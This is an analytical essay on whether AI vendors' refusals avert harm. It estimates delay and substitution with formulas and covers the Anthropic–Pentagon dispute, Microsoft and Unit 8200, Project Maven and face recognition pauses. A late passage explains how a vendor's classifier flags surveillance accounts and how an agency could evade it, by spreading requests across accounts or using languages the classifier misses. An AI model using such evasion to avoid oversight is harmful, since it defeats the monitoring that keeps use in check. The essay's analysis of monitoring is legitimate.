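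The office may not have the staff to investigate everyone the model flags. If it can investigate only 2,000 claims, chosen at random from those flagged, it would investigate about 1,100 honest people and catch 900 frauds with the frontier model, compared with about 1,500 honest people and 490 frauds with the substitute. If it used no model and chose from all the claims at random, it would investigate about 1,960 honest people and catch 40 frauds, but nobody would face extra suspicion because of where they lived or how they wrote.

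## Estimating what a refusal changes in practice

An estimate of what a refusal changes has to include how long the customer takes to switch to another model, as well as how much of the work the substitute does afterwards. Capability tests don't measure switching time, but the refused use may not happen until the substitute is running. A benefits office that loses one model may install another within a week, while a military intelligence unit may need a year.

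### What slows a switch

Getting permission to use a replacement model on the Pentagon's classified networks takes much longer than swapping it in. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models" on those networks, but Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there "takes months and months and months." In a March 2026 Reuters report carried by Air Force Times, Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

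The software around the model also has to change. Maven relied on prompts and automated workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Palantir had to rebuild parts of the system. Such software can matter more than the model. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who can do in 20 minutes at home with Claude what takes four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government's platform, which offered no way to build agents or connect a model to an inbox. The twelvefold gap is therefore a poor measure of how much better Claude is than the models on that platform.

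People are slow to give up a tool they like. According to Air Force Times, some Pentagon staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement of Claude, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle. Others went back to searching data by hand in Excel. Kahn also expected more errors at first, because people who have learned to look for Claude's mistakes may miss the different mistakes another model makes.

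An agency that turns to an open model needs somewhere to run it. An agency with ordinary data can pay a hosting company and start the same day, but one with classified data may have to wait for machines approved to handle it.

An American agency may also be unable to use the best open models, because most of them are Chinese. The defence authorisation act for 2026 told the Pentagon to keep AI from DeepSeek and certain other Chinese companies off its systems, and restricted contractors' use of such models in defence work. Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, the open models in Anthropic's surveillance tests, are both Chinese, so their scores may be a poor guide to what the Pentagon could do with an open model. An Iranian agency doesn't face this problem, but a fair estimate for an American buyer would use the best open model it may lawfully run, which may trail the frontier by more than the few months that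 Epoch AI found for open models in general.

The delay depends most of all on how many vendors refuse. If only one does, the delay lasts only as long as the buyer takes to switch to another vendor. If they all do, the buyer has to use an open model, and may first have to wait for one that is good enough.

Private companies can move much faster than governments. Days after the Pentagon banned Claude, Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reported that ten defence start-ups backed by one investor had already pulled back from using the model in defence work and were replacing it.

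The delay caused by a refusal is the time between when the programme would have started with the refused model and when it actually starts. This can be shorter than the time spent switching models. For example, if an agency needs a year to buy data and write software, it can get a three-month security approval for the replacement model during that year, so the refusal doesn't delay the programme.

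### A simple estimate

Suppose a programme would do harm *h* each month, and the estimate covers the next T months. Without a refusal, the total harm is hT. With one, the programme does nothing for D months and then runs on a substitute that does a share *s* of the work, so it does harm sh in each of the remaining T − D months. The harm averted is the difference:

hT − sh(T − D) = hD + (1 − s)h(T − D)

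The first term on the right is the harm avoided during the delay. The second is the harm avoided because the substitute is worse at the job. Dividing by *hT* gives the share of the harm averted, and *h* cancels out, so a reader can compare two refusals of the same use without estimating the size of the harm.

The table covers two cases, each over three years and over ten. In the first, an agency has no approved alternative and must certify one. In the second, a rival's model is already on the agency's network.

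| Case | D | s | T | Harm averted | Share averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approved alternative | 9 months | 0.95 | 36 months | 10.35h | 29% |
| Rival already approved | 1 month | 0.98 | 36 months | 1.7h | 5% |
| No approved alternative | 9 months | 0.95 | 120 months | 14.55h | 12% |
| Rival already approved | 1 month | 0.98 | 120 months | 3.38h | 3% |

In the first case, the delay accounts for 9 of the 10.35 months' worth of harm averted, so the difference in quality between the two models hardly matters. Over ten years, the share averted falls by more than half because the delay happens only once. Over a long enough period, the share approaches 1 − s, which probably shrinks too because open models keep improving. Someone can therefore make a refusal look more or less important by choosing a shorter or longer period, but the amount of harm averted during the delay stays the same.

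All the inputs in these cases are guesses. Procurement records and interviews can narrow the estimate of D afterwards, as they do for the Pentagon, and a test on the buyer's own data can measure how well the substitute works. But the analyst has to choose T, and the estimate assumes that harm is the same every month, which is rarely true. A monitoring system that is six months late does much less harm if the delay covers an election than if it covers a quiet summer.

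The least reliable assumption is that a substitute that does 95% of the work does 95% of the harm. In the earlier benefits office example, the weaker model put 4,900 honest people under suspicion instead of 1,960. If that is the harm, the substitute does 2.5 times as much of it, so *s* is 2.5. The second term is then negative, and over 36 months the refusal increases the harm unless it delays the programme by more than 21.6 months.

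The formula also assumes that the buyer always goes ahead. If there is a 10% chance that the buyer drops the programme, the share averted rises from 29% to 36% in the first case and from 5% to 14% in the second. When substitutes are easy to get, most of the refusal's expected effect may come from this small chance. Outsiders can rarely estimate it, because agencies don't announce the programmes they decided not to run.

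### Pushing users to models nobody monitors

A refusal can also do harm by pushing the user to a model the vendor can't monitor. A vendor that keeps a customer may block the worst requests, warn the victims or publish what it finds. Mali's finished interception platform and CopyCop's server both run local models, so no vendor can do any of this in their case.

Let *e* be the extra monthly harm, as a fraction of *h*, that the programme does once nobody monitors it. The estimate becomes:

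hD + (1 − s − e)h(T − D)

If *e* is 0.10, refusing in the first case still averts 21% of the harm over 36 months, but refusing in the second adds 5% instead of averting 5%. Refusal breaks even when *e* is just under 0.05 in the second case and 0.38 in the first. A vendor can therefore mostly ignore this term if it expects a long delay, but not if its customer can switch in a month.

Nobody has measured *e*, and it must vary a great deal. It is probably high when the vendor reads a customer's activity closely and would warn the customer's targets. It is close to zero when the vendor can't see the activity, which may be the case for most classified work. *e* applies only if the vendor would otherwise have kept serving the customer, and a vendor that knowingly did so in order to watch would be contributing to the harm *h* in the meantime.

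### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best-documented test of such an estimate. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic called the question routine, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, took it as a sign that the company might cut off the software. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Michael then warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the department depended on a single supplier and had no alternative.

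That month Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Anthropic had already dropped most of its restrictions for national security customers but kept its two red lines. On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to accept the new term, according to the account of the court record in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The government threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would shut its products out of defence work, and to use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply them. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

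The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reported that Hegseth announced the label, gave the company six months to hand its work to another provider, and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it. Hegseth made the label formal on 3 March. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, by 2 September.

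The Pentagon kept using Claude in the meantime, including in the war with Iran. According to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), Amodei said he wanted to make sure troops did not lose important tools during major combat operations. Because Anthropic refused two uses and kept supplying the rest, the Pentagon never had to do without a frontier model, which limits what the episode can show about delay.

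The Pentagon was slow to start replacing Claude. In mid-March its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to begin moving the operations in Iran to another model, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). By May the department had its agreements with eight companies. In June it was testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models to replace Claude across those networks, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

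On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said Maven and Palantir's other work had moved "months ago." The Pentagon missed its own deadline by a few weeks, but for most of its systems it beat the forecast of 12 to 18 months. Saunders may still have been right about some of them, since his estimate was for replacing an old system with a new one, and swapping the model inside Maven is a smaller change. The last 10% may also have included the work that was hardest to move.

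Michael named OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok as the replacements in Maven. The eight companies with agreements also included Nvidia and the start-up Reflection AI, which both offer open models. An open model would address Michael's original worry better than ChatGPT does, because its developer can't change or withdraw a copy that the Pentagon already has. But there is no public evidence that Nvidia's or Reflection AI's models took over any of Claude's work. Rival frontier vendors mostly replaced Claude, so the episode doesn't show that a small open model would have been good enough.

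People disagreed about how well the replacements worked. In March, one contractor told Reuters that Claude was "the best" and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September, Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster than either. Michael had an incentive to praise the replacements, and the contractor may have resented the extra work. The models also improved in the six months between those comments. A reasonable guess is that *s* was close to 1 by September and somewhat lower in the spring.

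### Two courts, two labels

The Pentagon had applied the label under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she called the government's record of its reasons "slim." She found that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech and had not given it proper notice or a chance to respond, and that the first law covers threats such as sabotage, not a vendor openly insisting on contract terms. Her order also struck down the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

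The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. The second law, passed in 2018, covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that manipulation includes restrictions a vendor imposes openly and with good intentions, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulating AI.

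The two courts also emphasised different facts about how much control Anthropic had. Lin found that the red lines existed only in the contract, that Anthropic could not enforce them technically once the Pentagon was running Claude, and that the company could not directly see how the department used it. The appeals court stressed that Claude's training had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic could change that training with each new version, and the majority thought the department could not be expected to keep using an old one.

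These findings are compatible. A model can refuse a single request that looks harmful and still be unable to detect that a thousand harmless-looking requests add up to mass surveillance. If Lin was right that Anthropic couldn't see the department's activity, the extra harm from losing the vendor's monitoring, *e*, was close to zero here. In Axios's *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, one source doubted that Anthropic could see enough to be comfortable with every use, while another said it could and was confident that the department followed its policies.

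On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, only the label under the 2018 law stands. The government can also appeal against Lin's ruling, so the litigation may last for years.

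None of these rulings is likely to change how quickly the Pentagon replaces Claude. Lin's preliminary order in March and her final order both left the department free to stop using Anthropic's products and move to other providers. The rulings matter more for whether the next vendor refuses. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's account, the label cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. If she is right, vendors are less likely to refuse together, and a buyer will usually have a frontier model to switch to.

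### What the refusal delayed

Suppose the Pentagon had wanted to use AI in a way that Anthropic forbids, such as combing through Americans' purchased location records. If the move to other models began as soon as Stanley suggested, the Pentagon could first have used one for this about two months after the refusal. By September, six and a half months after the refusal, nearly all the classified work had moved. With *s* at 1 and a period of 36 months, the refusal would have averted about 6% to 18% of the harm. The figure could be lower, because such a programme would also have needed data, lawyers and new software, which officials could have arranged while they waited for another model.

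But the Pentagon said it did not intend to use AI in either of the forbidden ways, according to an early version of an NPR article preserved in Stealth Edit Watch's *NPR Expands Context on Anthropic-Pentagon Feud*. If that was true, *h* was zero throughout the transition and the refusal averted nothing, however long the switch took. If officials change their minds in 2028, the switch will already be over and they will have several approved vendors to choose from, so the refusal will not delay them.

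The denial may have been false, or true only in the government's narrow sense of mass surveillance, which excludes the analysis of purchased data. Nobody outside the government can tell, and an estimate of the refusal's effect can't be better than the information about what the buyer wanted.

The formula leaves out the effect of staff who were slow to give up Claude. While they kept using it, the department's main classified model was still subject to Anthropic's two red lines, so their reluctance prolonged the restrictions, though only by a few months and for work done with Claude.

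The refusal probably also shortened the delay any future refusal can cause. In March, Michael said on the All-In podcast, as Ma reported, that he wanted several vendors on "the same exact terms because I need redundancy." By September he was calling it a mistake to rely on a single model, with or without a dispute. The Pentagon was already negotiating with OpenAI, Google and xAI before the break, so it would presumably have added vendors anyway, but it had a stronger reason to hurry afterwards. A vendor that expects to refuse only once should refuse the use it most wants to prevent.

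### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was already running its surveillance programme when Microsoft refused it service. From 2022, the unit used Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store intercepted phone calls of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) describes a system reportedly designed to analyse millions of calls a day. By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data.

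*The Guardian* and two Israeli outlets revealed the programme on 6 August 2025. Microsoft opened a review and on 25 September cut off the unit's access to some storage and AI services. *The Guardian* reported that the unit had already moved the calls out of the Netherlands, within days of the August article, and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Israeli officials told the local press that the unit had backed up its data in advance and that the cut-off did not damage the military's capabilities.

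Moving 11,500 terabytes in a week takes a connection of about 150 gigabits a second. Office lines are far slower than that, but a large data centre can have one that fast. The unit also had 50 days between the article and the cut-off, plenty of time to copy the data over a slower connection. A vendor that announces a review before it acts gives the customer time to leave, though a company can hardly close an intelligence agency's account because of one newspaper report.

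The officials who said there was no damage had an interest in saying so. Copying files is also easier than rebuilding the software that searches them, and nobody has reported how long the unit took to get its analysis running again elsewhere. If the storage move caused no delay but the AI tools took three months to replace, the refusal prevented about 8% of the harm the analysis would have caused over three years.

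An earlier refusal might have had more effect. By Berger's account, the unit went to Microsoft because it lacked the infrastructure to hold a whole population's phone calls. It needed secure buildings and enough computing power to process the calls, which could have taken a year or more to build. The disks were probably not the obstacle, since 11,500 terabytes fit on fewer than 600 drives of 20 terabytes each. Even after an earlier refusal, another cloud company could have taken the work. EFF urged Google and Amazon to follow Microsoft's example and reported that neither had substantively answered its earlier letters about their work for Israel.

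Berger warns that if companies do this often, security agencies may stop relying on private providers, particularly foreign ones. The Pentagon chose more vendors instead, but both responses reduce the effect of a future refusal. An agency that uses its own servers also has no outside supplier who can see what it does and raise questions.

### Google and Project Maven

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven shows what can happen in the longer term after a vendor refuses. Maven was then a Pentagon programme to detect people and vehicles in drone video. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's part in it, and some resigned. In June 2018, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract, which ran until March 2019. It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

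The Pentagon had about nine months' notice of Google's exit from Maven, and other contractors were already at work. Google had also described its contribution as helping the department use TensorFlow, its software for building models, which anyone could download for free. By the end of 2019, the press was reporting that Palantir had taken over part of the work. In 2024, the Army gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, the software that would later help choose targets in Iran. Nobody has published a measurement of how long Google's exit delayed Maven, if it did at all.

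After eight years, the first term of the formula is a small share of the total. Even if Google's exit had stopped Maven completely for nine months, that would be about 9% of the 99 months between the announcement and September 2026. The second term was probably small too, since the programme eventually grew far beyond what it was when Google left.

Google's position didn't last either. It dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025 and signed its weak agreement with the Pentagon in April 2026. If a vendor later reverses its refusal, the estimate should treat the reversal as a limit on D, because the buyer can go back to that vendor even if no substitute has appeared by then.

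### The pauses on police face recognition

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies restricted their face recognition technology within days. IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition. Amazon stopped police from using its Rekognition service for a year and later extended the pause indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until a national law governed it.

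None of the three was the main supplier to the police, and specialist companies such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI carried on, so this was not a case in which every vendor refused. Clearview had collected billions of photographs from the internet, and its chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that American police had used it for nearly a million searches. The refusals did not delay police forces that already had one of these suppliers.

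The substitute may also have been worse for the public. Amazon's service let police compare a face with their own collection, usually of arrest photographs, whereas Clearview also searches pictures of people who have never been arrested. If the pause led some forces to switch to Clearview, it increased the number of people each of their searches covered. There is no good evidence on how many switched for this reason, and Clearview was already growing quickly before 2020.

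Amazon hoped that a year would give Congress time to pass rules, but more than six years later there is still no national law on police face recognition. Boston banned city agencies from using the technology the same month Amazon acted, and Portland, Oregon, followed in September. Campaigns for such bans had begun before the companies acted, though, and San Francisco had passed one in 2019. A city ban applies whichever company supplies the software, so a police force in Boston could not get around it by signing up with Clearview. It could still ask another agency to run a search. Bans can also be loosened, as in New Orleans, which banned the technology in late 2020 and let its police use it again in 2022.

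## What a red line is worth when the use goes ahead anyway

If a vendor refuses to help an agency monitor people's messages, the agency may be using another model to do it a week later. The formula for harm averted counts only the effect on that one programme, so in this case it gives the refusal almost no value. But the refusal may also influence other companies and legislators, and the public may learn something about the agency from it. Some people also think a vendor should refuse to take part in a wrong even when it can't prevent it.

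### Whether a refusal can set a norm

Dwarkesh Patel, who estimated the cost of monitoring every American camera, argues that once surveillance is cheap, only the political expectation that "this is not something we do here" prevents it. He praised Anthropic's refusal because it helps set that expectation. He doesn't claim that refusals will keep the technology from the government. He expects open models to be capable of mass surveillance by late 2027 or 2028, and concludes that "individual acts of corporate courage" can't solve the problem without laws and norms. Open models may be capable sooner than he expects, since his camera estimate already uses the price of one.

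A company's refusal can affect what people expect of the government, partly because officials have to respond to it. In February the Pentagon said it did not intend to use AI in either of the ways Anthropic forbids. An official who later starts a programme for either use has to contradict that statement or call the programme something else, whichever model it runs on. Managers at the next company asked can also point to a competitor that refused.

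Patel compares the norm he wants against mass surveillance with the one against using nuclear weapons. But everyone would know within hours if a country used a nuclear weapon, whereas a government can spy on its people in secret for years. In Patel's own example, the NSA collected practically every American telephone record, with secret court approval, on the theory that they were all "relevant" to investigations. The public learned of this from Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. A norm against mass surveillance therefore needs people who can find out when it is broken and are willing to tell others.

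### How far Anthropic's red lines spread

OpenAI had adopted similar red lines by the day after Anthropic refused, when Axios published *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). OpenAI's Pentagon agreement, announced a day later, came with a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The company repeated all three in July in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). They were still its stated position on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

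The dispute may also have tightened OpenAI's contract. In Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, anonymous readers pointed out that the contract allowed "all lawful purposes," and they found nothing in the published wording to stop the Pentagon from analysing purchased data about Americans in bulk. On 2 March, OpenAI announced a new clause covering "commercially acquired" personal information, and said that the NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would need a new agreement. OpenAI doesn't say that its critics caused the change, but they had been asking about these points. If they did, Anthropic's refusal left the Pentagon with a more restricted substitute than it would otherwise have had.

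People still disagree about how much the new wording restricts. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argues that American governments have previously stretched "technically legal" to cover sweeping surveillance.

Many Google and OpenAI employees shared Anthropic's red lines. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported over 450 signatures, almost 400 from Google, on a letter that urged both companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands. By 10 March the total was nearly 900, according to Fortune (2026), and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, had resigned over its Pentagon deal.

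Google signed its own agreement in April anyway. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that a protest letter at Google had about a thousand signatures. One person told Fortune that the company had learned from the staff protests over Project Maven and shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise. Google's weaker contract does mention both red lines, so more companies have adopted the wording than are willing to enforce it.

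Congress responded quickly, but no bill has yet become law. Two weeks after the refusal, Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) reported that Senator Adam Schiff was writing a bill on both subjects. *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), from Senator Elissa Slotkin's office, describes another, which would bar the Pentagon from three uses of AI, including mass domestic surveillance. In June, *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026), from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office, announced a third, which would also forbid the development of offensive fully autonomous weapons. Slotkin expected her bill to go into the draft of the annual defence bill. In NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, she called this a real sign of agreement between the parties.

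The draft was milder than these bills. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee mostly followed a text by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The draft requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over weapons, a phrase from the Pentagon's existing directive. More concretely, operators must be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system must record how it selected targets. The draft also forbids AI to decide on a nuclear launch, as members of both parties had proposed in 2023. But the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the draft's protections against domestic surveillance were less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' bills.

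The committee therefore took up human control of weapons largely in a form the Pentagon already accepted, and did much less about surveillance. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the defence bill that the full House had passed by mid-October with the Senate committee's version, which the full Senate had not yet passed. A week later, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include robust limits, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. Most of the sponsors are Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, so their bills may do better next year.

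### What the public learns from a refusal

According to a speaker at the Hoover Institution, the Pentagon had already accepted nearly the same two restrictions in the summer of 2025, when it signed a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The contract attracted little attention, and most people heard about the restrictions only when the Pentagon wanted them removed and Anthropic refused. Gantt (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* that if the Pentagon had quietly agreed to the restrictions, voters would have learned less about how the administration approaches military AI.

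The public usually learns nothing from a vendor's refusal unless the vendor announces it. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported on a contract document in which the Pentagon sought a model with "minimal refusal rates." OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the clause. A government lawyer confirmed that the clause was in the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. If OpenAI's account is correct, the company turned down a request that many people would have wanted to know about, and the public found out only in September, through The Intercept's lawsuit for government records. Journalists can sometimes get this information without a vendor's help, as they did here.

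Even Anthropic's public refusal revealed more about the contract terms the Pentagon wanted than about what the Pentagon planned to do. Boaz Barak, quoted in Transformer, said the Pentagon had not asked OpenAI to support the analysis of bulk data on Americans. Wittes presumed that the Pentagon already had uses for Claude that Anthropic's policy blocked, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

A vendor that keeps working for the government can still promise to tell the public when that work changes in an important way. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, Barak wrote that OpenAI's leaders had promised to announce any start of work with the Pentagon's intelligence agencies. People would then learn about the change as it happened, provided that OpenAI kept the promise and secrecy rules allowed the announcement.

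### What a vendor can see if it stays

Vendors have uncovered some programmes that outsiders might otherwise never have heard of. Anthropic could describe Mali's interception platform because the consultant who designed it used Claude. If he had used a self-hosted model from the start, Anthropic would have had nothing to report.

A vendor can no longer see a user's work after closing the account, but it still can after declining a single request. If OpenAI had closed the user's account when ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, it would have missed the user's status report on the campaign. A vendor can also watch for a while, publish what it finds and then close the account, as Anthropic and OpenAI often do. But other users learn from each published report that the vendor is monitoring use, which gives the careful ones a reason to host their own models.

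Barak argues that a vendor's safeguards don't have to be perfect to prevent mass surveillance, because of its "mass" nature. He doesn't explain why, but a simple calculation supports him. Suppose a vendor's classifier flags 1% of the requests that belong to a surveillance programme and 0.1% of ordinary requests. It would be nearly useless against someone who sends only one surveillance request. The table shows the average number of flags an account would receive.

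| Requests from one account | Surveillance programme | Ordinary customer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 flags | 0.05 flags |
| 5,000 | 50 flags | 5 flags |
| 500,000 | 5,000 flags | 500 flags |

After 5,000 requests the two accounts are easy to tell apart, because an ordinary customer would almost never receive more than 15 flags. An agency that sorts five million messages a day sends that many requests in less than two minutes. The agency could avoid notice by spreading the work over thousands of accounts, though that would be awkward for a government department with a single contract. The calculation also assumes that the classifier's mistakes are independent, but a classifier that can't read Bambara will miss every request in Bambara, however many there are.

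Imperfect safeguards are more useful for alerting the vendor to a prohibited use than for blocking it. If a model refuses a fifth of an agency's requests, the agency still gets results for the rest and can send the refused ones to an open model. Someone at the vendor has to act on the alerts for them to matter.

Some abuses would not set off the alarm. Barak imagines a tax agency staffed by AI, whose leaders order audits of their political enemies. Each audit could look routine, because the model carrying it out would have no information about why the leaders chose that person. A human auditor who reads the news might notice a pattern.

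All of this depends on whether the vendor can see the requests. OpenAI runs its models for the Pentagon only in the cloud, with classifiers that it controls, and says this lets it verify that the department respects its red lines. A national security lawyer consulted for *All Lawful Use* was very sceptical that the Pentagon would give OpenAI's staff a meaningful role in sensitive work, and OpenAI accepts that it may have limited visibility there. Being able to monitor use is therefore a weak reason to keep a classified contract, though it is a good reason to hesitate before banning an ordinary account.

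### "If I don't, someone else will"

Philosophers have long debated the excuse that a harm would happen anyway, often using weapons research as the example. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover imagined 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people are each about to eat a bowl of 100 beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have done no harm, yet the village goes hungry. Glover answered that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to every villager, which adds up to one whole lunch. By the same reasoning, a vendor whose model does 1% of the work in each of 100 surveillance programmes can't dismiss its share as too small to count.

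The excuse that someone else will do it is different, because then the villagers lose the same number of beans whether or not this bandit joins in. Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's principle that a lie may come into the world, "but not through me," rejects this excuse. Glover was unwilling to accept the principle as an absolute rule, since a person who follows it at any cost may care more about clean hands than about the victims. But he also thought that people who make the excuse often overlook side effects, such as the example they set. A vendor therefore first needs to check that a substitute really exists, because the vendor profits from believing that one does. If one does exist, the case for refusing rests on side effects, such as those on norms and public information.

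Bernard Williams gave a different answer in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist with small children, badly needs a job. An older colleague can get him one in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague tells him that if he refuses, the job will go to someone without such scruples, who will probably pursue the research more eagerly. If only the consequences matter, George should obviously accept. Williams thought he would be right to refuse, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, and because requiring George to set aside his deepest convictions whenever that would produce better consequences is an attack on his integrity.

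If Williams is right, a vendor may refuse a contract even when a more eager competitor will take it. But a company might not have integrity in his sense, since a new chief executive can quickly change its commitments. Its employees do, and Kalinowski's resignation from OpenAI is quite close to George's case. Anthropic also refused less than George did, because it kept supplying the military for everything except two uses.

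Refusals by individuals also used to have a practical effect. Barak notes that East Germany's secret police relied on about 1% of the population as informants, on top of its full-time staff. Any one informant could truthfully have said that someone else would do the job, but the system would have struggled if most of them had refused. When software replaces the informants and clerks, a government needs only a few vendors to cooperate, and with a self-hosted model it may need none.

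Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) argues that small contributions can matter because of their expected consequences. In his example, a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25, so most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 causes the butcher to order another crate. The expected effect of buying one chicken is therefore an order for one more, which makes "it probably makes no difference" a poor excuse even when it is true.

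A vendor's refusal also has some chance of being the one that leaves the buyer with no supplier. But that happens only if every other capable vendor refuses too. If there are *n* others and each refuses independently with probability *p*, the chance is *p* to the power *n*:

| Chance that each other vendor refuses | 2 other vendors | 7 other vendors |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 25% | 0.8% |
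| 80% | 64% | 21% |
| 90% | 81% | 48% |

If there are seven other vendors, as the Pentagon's eight agreements suggest, one vendor's refusal will almost certainly not stop the use unless the others are very likely to refuse too. In 2019, the philosopher Mark Budolfson made the related objection to Kagan that real supply chains contain waste and slack, so the chance that one purchase changes an order can be far lower than 1 in 25. An open-weight model that is good enough for the task is equivalent to unlimited slack. The buyer can use it whoever refuses, so every figure in the table falls to zero.

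The table also shows why norms matter to this argument. If one vendor's refusal raises the other two vendors' chances of refusing from 50% to 80% each, the chance that all three refuse rises from 25% to 64%. Kagan's argument therefore gives a vendor the strongest reason to refuse when only a few companies can do the work and they influence each other's decisions.

### Private red lines and public law

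Gantt, a law student at Harvard, agrees with Anthropic's red lines but thinks Anthropic shouldn't be the one to set them. Gantt argues that the public didn't elect Anthropic's leaders and can't vote them out, yet they decide for almost 350 million Americans what the military may do with an important technology by attaching conditions to a defence contract. Robert Wiblin, who rejects this argument, summarises it as the view that companies shouldn't dictate how an elected government uses military technology.

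Patel also sympathises with the Pentagon on this point. He asks readers to imagine Elon Musk offering a Democratic administration access to Starlink, his satellite network, while reserving the right to cut it off if he decides that a war lacks Congress's approval. No defence secretary could let military operations depend on that condition, even though it sounds reasonable. Patel thinks the Pentagon would have been within its rights to decline Anthropic's terms and buy elsewhere, but he objects to its attempt to punish the company.

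Wittes gives the usual reply, that a company may decide which uses it will sell its product for and the government may choose another product. That holds only if there is another product. If one company were the only possible supplier, its conditions would restrict the government much as a law does, and Patel says that a private company should not hold such a position. Critics therefore can't fully press both the complaint that Anthropic's refusal changes nothing and the complaint that it takes a decision away from voters, because the first assumes the Pentagon can replace Claude within months and the second assumes it can't.

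Gantt makes a stronger case when he calls these protections brittle. A new board could drop a red line without asking anyone, and he expects shareholders to push for this, since Anthropic filed in June to sell shares to the public. The pressure may be weaker than he suggests, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors can weigh a public purpose against profit. But Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons lasted less than seven years, even though Google had a strong business without military contracts.

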